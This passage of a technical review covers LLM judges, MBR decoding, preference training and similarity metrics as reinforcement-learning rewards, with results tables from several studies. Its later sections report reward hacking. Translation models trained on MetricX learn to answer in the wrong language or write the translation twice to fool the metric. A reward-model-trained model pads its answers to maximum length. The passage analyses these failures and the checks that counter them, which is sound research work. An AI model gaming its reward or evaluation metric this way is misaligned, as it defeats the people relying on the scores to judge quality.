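In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five 2026 language models. At those prices, 870 judgments would cost about $0.27 to $6.33 per answer. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. These models cost $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000 comparisons, or about $0.02 to $0.17 per answer. They were 65–78% accurate on a set of varied user questions, compared with 72–80% for the 2026 language models.

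These models were tested as judges of which of two answers is better, so the utility would be the probability that $h$ is better than $r$. MBR decoding would then treat the other samples as competing answers instead of approximations of the right answer, and a candidate's average utility would estimate the share of them it beats. An excellent answer unlike all the others could win, but only if the model correctly judges it to be better.

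When a language model judges each pair, a knockout tournament takes far fewer model calls than comparing every pair. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses one to choose among eight candidates in seven matches. In each match, several judges compare the two candidates, each on a single aspect such as logical soundness, and the majority decides. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, so a tournament with five aspects takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls.

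Guan and Du tested newer models than Wu and colleagues did: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 8B. The tournament did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, ahead of majority voting, a reward model and judges that approved or rejected each answer separately. This suggests that comparing answers still helps with stronger models. But the method doesn't compute an expected utility, and the tasks were mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chess, where a program can check the answers. The results are therefore little evidence of how well an LLM judge would choose among emails or conversational replies from a current model.

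### Training the model on the selected outputs

Another way to avoid the cost is to judge the samples once and train the model on the results. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on 3,000 example conversations. They then sampled 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts and kept the answers with the highest and lowest expected utility, $y^+$ and $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model on these pairs by minimising

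$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy from the start of the round, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Wu and colleagues did this three times with fresh prompts:

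| Model and decoding | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, greedy | 5.18% | 8.24% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before DPO, MBR with Prometheus | 9.99% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| After DPO on MBR pairs, greedy | 8.86% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| After DPO on best-of-N pairs, greedy | 6.40% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |

The trained models matched or beat MBR decoding in three of the four columns while generating only one answer per prompt. In 60 comparisons, volunteers preferred the trained 13B model's answer 28 times and the original model's 6 times, with 26 ties, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

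The three rounds of training used about 1.2 million grades, as many as MBR decoding with 30 candidates would need for roughly 1,400 answers. A model with many users soon gives more answers than that, so training it takes fewer grades overall than using MBR decoding for every answer.

The bad examples mattered, since the 7B model reached only 6.48% on AlpacaEval after three rounds when Wu and colleagues trained it just to imitate the winners. The choice of utility also mattered, since the 7B model scored only 5.42% after DPO on pairs chosen with ROUGE. An outside judge may not be necessary. Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.52 when the instruction-tuned version of the same model was the judge, and to 7.55 when Prometheus was.

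Training on MBR pairs also made the answers longer in every round. AlpacaEval corrects for length but MT-Bench does not, so some of the MT-Bench gain may come from the grader's bias toward longer answers. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

*Semantic Voting* (2025) describes a version that takes less compute and needs no LLM judge. It clusters the samples by their embeddings, then uses the most and least central answers of the largest cluster as the DPO pair. This avoids the judge's biases but depends on the largest cluster containing good answers.

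### Biases of the judges

Averaging over pseudo-references doesn't remove a judge's bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, and training on the selected outputs can pass the bias on to the model. A judge also tends to overrate the outputs it was used to select, so the results should be checked with a different judge.

Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that three preferred longer answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. The old advice that judges favour long answers may therefore be wrong for a current judge.

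**Style and tone.** These biases are larger and persist. *Judging the Judges* reports bias scores of 0.10 to 0.76 for style and at most 0.04 for position. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and added padding or an emotional tone to one answer in each pair. The 2026 judges' accuracy at picking the clearer answer fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgment, because an angry or padded rewrite can be less clear. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also made judges less likely to choose it.

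Swapping the order of two answers used to change many verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after sending the same prompt again. The excess was 37 and 21 per 100 for the two 2024 judges, but at most 6 for the 2026 ones. Typed decision models still had an excess of up to 24, so they need to compare each pair in both orders. Position matters less when the judge grades a candidate against a pseudo-reference, since every candidate takes the same place in the prompt.

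Judges can favour text from their own model or model family, a bias that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) examines. This bias should have little effect on selection when all candidates come from one model, but it can distort comparisons between models.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a model's agreement with people depended on the range of the grading scale. Qwen2.5 models did best with 1 to 5, while Llama 3.1 8B did best with 3 to 7. The two scales should give the same ranking, since the second only adds two to each grade.

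Warning the judge about its biases may not be enough. The prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' test already contained an instruction to ignore length and order. It is safer to test the judge on the task itself by padding a few dozen candidates, or altering their tone, and checking whether their grades change.

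## Using similarity to a reference as a training reward

Reinforcement learning can use a metric as the training reward. The model samples several answers to a prompt, the metric scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. After training, the model writes one answer per prompt, without scoring. According to *RIVAL* (2025), researchers have used BLEU this way in translation since at least 2016. Recent work extends the method to neural metrics and to open-ended instructions, with conflicting results.

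### From scores to training

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, such as its similarity to a written reference. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. Many versions add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

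GRPO converts rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 into advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.930, 0.931, 0.932 and 0.933 give the same advantages, so BERTScore's narrow range is not a problem in itself. But if four answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of the metric's errors, GRPO still gives them advantages as large as those it would give for real differences in quality.

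### How training differs from selection

MBR decoding can only choose among outputs the model has sampled for that prompt, whereas training can make a rare kind of output common. Suppose a translation model copies the source sentence in one of every 10,000 outputs. A pool of 32 samples for MBR decoding has a 0.3% chance of containing a copy. A training run with 5,000 prompts and eight samples for each draws 40,000 outputs, so about four should be copies. If the metric overrates copies, rewarding each one makes copying slightly more likely on other prompts too, and later samples contain more copies.

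The other difference is in what the answers are compared with. Training usually has one written reference per prompt, which stands for every valid answer. If the reference is an email, a good list of steps gets a low reward. The model doesn't see the reference when it answers, so the best it can do is maximise its average reward over the references it might face:

$$\sum_{r} q(r \mid x)\, u(h, r)$$

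Here $q$ is the distribution of references the writers might produce for prompt $x$. This is again expected utility, but over the writers' references instead of the model's own samples, and it can favor compromises in the same way. In the router example, two texts in the same format had a similarity of 0.8, an email and a list had 0.3, and the compromise had 0.6 with either format. If half the references for such requests are emails and half are lists, an email gets an average reward of 0.55 and a compromise gets 0.60. Training on this reward can teach the model to write compromises, whereas selection can only return one that is already in the pool.

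Using several references per prompt can help, depending on how the program combines them. If it averages the scores, the compromise still comes out ahead. Taking the highest score solves the problem in this example, because a good email or a good list gets 0.8 and the compromise gets 0.6. BLEU instead counts a word sequence as matched if any of the references contains it, so a text that is half email and half list can match one reference with each half.

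### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The most surprising evidence in favour of simple metrics comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and had several language models write reference answers. They then checked how often each scorer preferred the same answer as the user:

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
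|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Another passage of the paper gives the largest reward model 75.6%, but BLEU came close to either figure. The strength of the reference writer mattered more than the number of references. Replacing a very weak writer with a strong one added at least 11 points, while going from one strong reference to five added at most about two. Gemini's references probably did worse than Claude's because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. ROUGE and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did.

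Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. The 5,000 training prompts, mostly writing tasks, were those on which the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference, written by a person or a language model. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Model | Before | Imitating the references | GRPO with BLEU | GRPO with the 8B reward model |
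|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models and came within 2.4 points of the reward model or beat it. A random reward barely changed the larger Qwen model (35.3) and made the smaller one worse (25.8), so the gains came from BLEU. For Llama, training to imitate the references worked best. For each model, the developers' instruction-tuned version scored higher than any of the trained versions in its row.

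The human evaluation is less convincing. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator may well have preferred the model trained with a reward model more often than the one trained with BLEU.

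On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the BLEU-trained Qwen 7B scored 66.7 and the reward-model version 67.2. These scores show no sign of lower quality in creative writing, where one might expect a single reference to do the most damage. But the benchmark grades one answer per prompt, so a model that had learned to write every story the same way could still score well.

### Where BERTScore and ROUGE failed

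Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They used GRPO to train two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The prompts came from Reddit's "explain like I'm five" forum, the Alpaca instruction collection and instructions that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. The references averaged 185 words.

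One of their four rewards was their own scorer, PrefBERT. It is built much like BLEURT, but its training data are 19,000 rated answers that include many long ones. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors graded answers to 150 prompts on the same scale:

| Training | GPT-4's grade, 1.5B model | GPT-4's grade, 3B model | Human grade, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
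|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO with a 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Training with either BERTScore or ROUGE-L as the reward lowered GPT-4's grades for both models, severely for the 1.5B model. The human graders, who graded only the 3B models, saw no harm and hardly any benefit. PrefBERT's human grade is also uncertain, because its overall grade of 3.36 is lower than its grade on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), which cannot be right.

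A scorer that uses no references can also fail, as the reward model did. By step 60, the 3B model trained with it was writing answers of the maximum length, which GPT-4 rated highly but people did not.

Li and colleagues suggest that the older metrics gave too weak a signal, since BERTScore rose by only 0.25 during training and ROUGE-L by 0.05. A small range can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of outputs. More likely, the score differences within a group had little to do with quality.

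A September 2026 experiment tests BERTScore on a task with an exact right answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a short text from another model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. For each text, the model wrote eight reconstructions, and DPO taught it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. To test the result, Qwen3-32B answered a question about the gist and another about a detail using only the reconstruction, then graded its answers against the original:

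| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's gist grade | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge's detail grade | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

The decline of 0.007 with BERTScore is too small to mean much. When Zhao and colleagues repeated training with their main reward, the gain in the gist grade varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.010. More importantly, training on BERTScore failed to raise even BERTScore, so the model did not overfit to the metric and apparently learned almost nothing from the preference pairs.

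The judge-based rewards had an advantage because the same model supplied the reward and the final grades. Still, training on the gist grade also improved answers about details. BERTScore fell in both judge-based runs, so anyone using it to monitor training would have stopped two successful runs.

### What could reconcile the results

The choice of metric is probably not the main reason Chang's and Li's results differ. In a smaller test, Chang and colleagues found that GRPO could do about as well with BERTScore as with BLEU.

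The quality of the references is a better explanation. Imitating the references improved all three of Chang's models but lowered the scores of Li's models by 0.64 and 1.00 points on GPT-4's scale. The references in Li's experiment were apparently worse than what the models could already write, so rewarding similarity to them made the models worse. Many were casual Reddit replies, and the Alpaca answers came from the old text-davinci-003. With BERTScore as the reward, the 1.5B model's grade fell by 1.27 points on the Reddit questions and by about 0.4 on each of the other two sets.

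The two studies also started from different kinds of models. Chang's Qwen models had no instruction tuning, so they could improve a lot just by learning to answer in the expected way. Li's models already answered that way, so further improvement required the metric to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, which is harder for any metric.

Chang's main training result used only one reference per prompt, so the number of references can't explain it. In a further test, a model trained with five references per prompt beat most of the models trained with one. Chang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.34 between how well a writer's references agreed with users and how good the trained model was, but this is based on only a handful of writers.

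It should also matter whether the prompt fixes the format. In one of Chang's examples, the answer must give the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. Any good answer has two parts and contains "6.1", so matching words is a reasonable test. A request for advice about a quarrel doesn't determine the format or content of the answer in this way. This account remains tentative because nobody has varied the references, the starting model and how open-ended the task is within one experiment. It also doesn't explain the reconstruction experiment, where the reference was the original text and so could not have been better.

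There is little evidence from dialogue, where a single reference should be least adequate. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to speak as a film character, using BERTScore similarity to one written line as part of the reward. The average grade GPT-5 mini gave the model rose from 69.8 to 73.1, but the training also used three other rewards, including one for describing the scene correctly.

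A reward can also compare prompts instead of answers. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), a small model infers the instruction from the answer alone, and the reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one. This requires no reference answer, so an email and a list that solve the same problem could both score well. Across 13 small models, this method picked the best of four answers 59.6% of the time when the others were off-topic, compared with 27.3% for the best way of using the same models as judges. When the issue was factual accuracy, its success rate was only 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, because a wrong answer can still make the instruction obvious.

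### Agreement among samples as the reward

A written reference isn't strictly necessary. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, use the average from MBR decoding as the reward:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \text{BLEURT}(y_i, y_j)$$

The $G$ samples serve as one another's pseudo-references. Training on outputs selected by MBR decoding has the same goal, but here every sample contributes to training, and the model generates new samples as it changes.

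They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to translate English into Japanese, Chinese and German, and graded the results with COMET, averaged over all six combinations:

| Method | COMET |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.616 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 0.638 |
| Imitating outputs chosen by MBR decoding | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding | 0.711 |
| GRPO with the model as its own judge | 0.714 |
| GRPO with agreement | 0.719 |
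| The same, without dividing by $\sigma$ | 0.748 |

The trained model matched MBR decoding while generating one translation instead of 32. On one-sentence news summaries, training raised Llama's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, while MBR decoding raised it only to 0.365. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding can only choose among the original model's samples, while training improves the samples themselves. Mistral gained no more from training than from MBR decoding, and the two smallest models in a wider test, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse.

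Training and evaluation for summarization took about five hours on a single GPU, while MBR decoding took two hours for 500 articles. At that rate, training takes less total time than MBR decoding when there are more than roughly 1,300 articles to summarize.

Agreement was also a steadier signal than self-judging. The self-judging model's COMET score fell from 0.707 to 0.465 with a different judging prompt. But Ichihara and colleagues collected no human ratings, and COMET is not an independent check on a model trained with BLEURT. They also report gains on a Japanese multiple-choice test of social bias, where Mistral's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 34.4%, but the questions have three options, so guessing would score about as well.

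This reward does not require the agreed answer to be right. If a model always gave the same wrong answer, its samples would match perfectly, and training would stop because their rewards would all be equal. In translation, most samples start out close to a correct answer, so moving towards the consensus usually helps.

In conversation, training on this reward could make replies much less varied. In the earlier dialogue example, 40% of the replies were versions of "Sounds good!", which averaged 0.54 against the pool, while the more varied questions averaged 0.36. MBR decoding would return the bland reply without changing the model, but training would make that reply more common, which would raise its score further. Once it made up 70% of the samples, it would average 0.72 and a question would average 0.33. Ichihara and colleagues tested only tasks where valid answers resemble one another,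 so we don't know how quickly this would happen in practice.

### How translation models exploit neural metrics

Translation is the task that suits these metrics best, and even there training can find their flaws. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, to raise its MetricX score. They had no reference translations for many languages, so MetricX saw only the source and the model's output. It turned out to be nearly blind to which language the output was in:

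| | Original model | MetricX alone | With a language check | With language and word checks | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the wrong language | 7.7% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 | 62 |

Training turned an occasional fault of the original model into its normal behaviour. xCOMET also fails to detect when a translation is in the wrong language. It gave 97.9 out of 100 to a translation that was in Korean instead of Chinese.

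A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, exploited MetricX differently, by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can also use a reference, which comes after the translation in its input, so the second copy looked like a perfectly matching reference.

Liu and colleagues address this with two checks. A program identifies the language of the translation, and if the language is wrong, the reward is −25, the lowest possible. Otherwise the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score. The alignment score is an F1 computed by matching words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, much as BERTScore does within one language. Padding lowers the precision and omissions lower the recall. With both checks, the average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, rose from 57.3 to 67.0.

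They also tested a milder use of the same reward, training the model to imitate the best of 32 samples. This improved the MetricX score from −7.42 to −6.70, where 0 is perfect, while reinforcement learning reached −5.40. Reinforcement learning optimized the model more strongly for the reward, which is an advantage only if the reward is sound.

Written references don't remove the problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, report that training on COMET or CometKiwi alone raised those scores while BLEU fell rapidly. A fall in BLEU is weak evidence by itself, but they attribute this one to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, which are real faults.

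They switched the reward to the sum of BLEU and COMET, and both scores then rose together. An output that copies source words may wrongly score well on COMET, but it will rarely match the reference's wording. However, with BLEU in the reward, it can no longer serve as the check that exposed the problem. In their final comparison, which averages BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, their 7-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, at 66.3 to 65.5. Two of those metrics were in the reward and the third is closely related to COMET, so a lead of that size could easily be metric overfitting.
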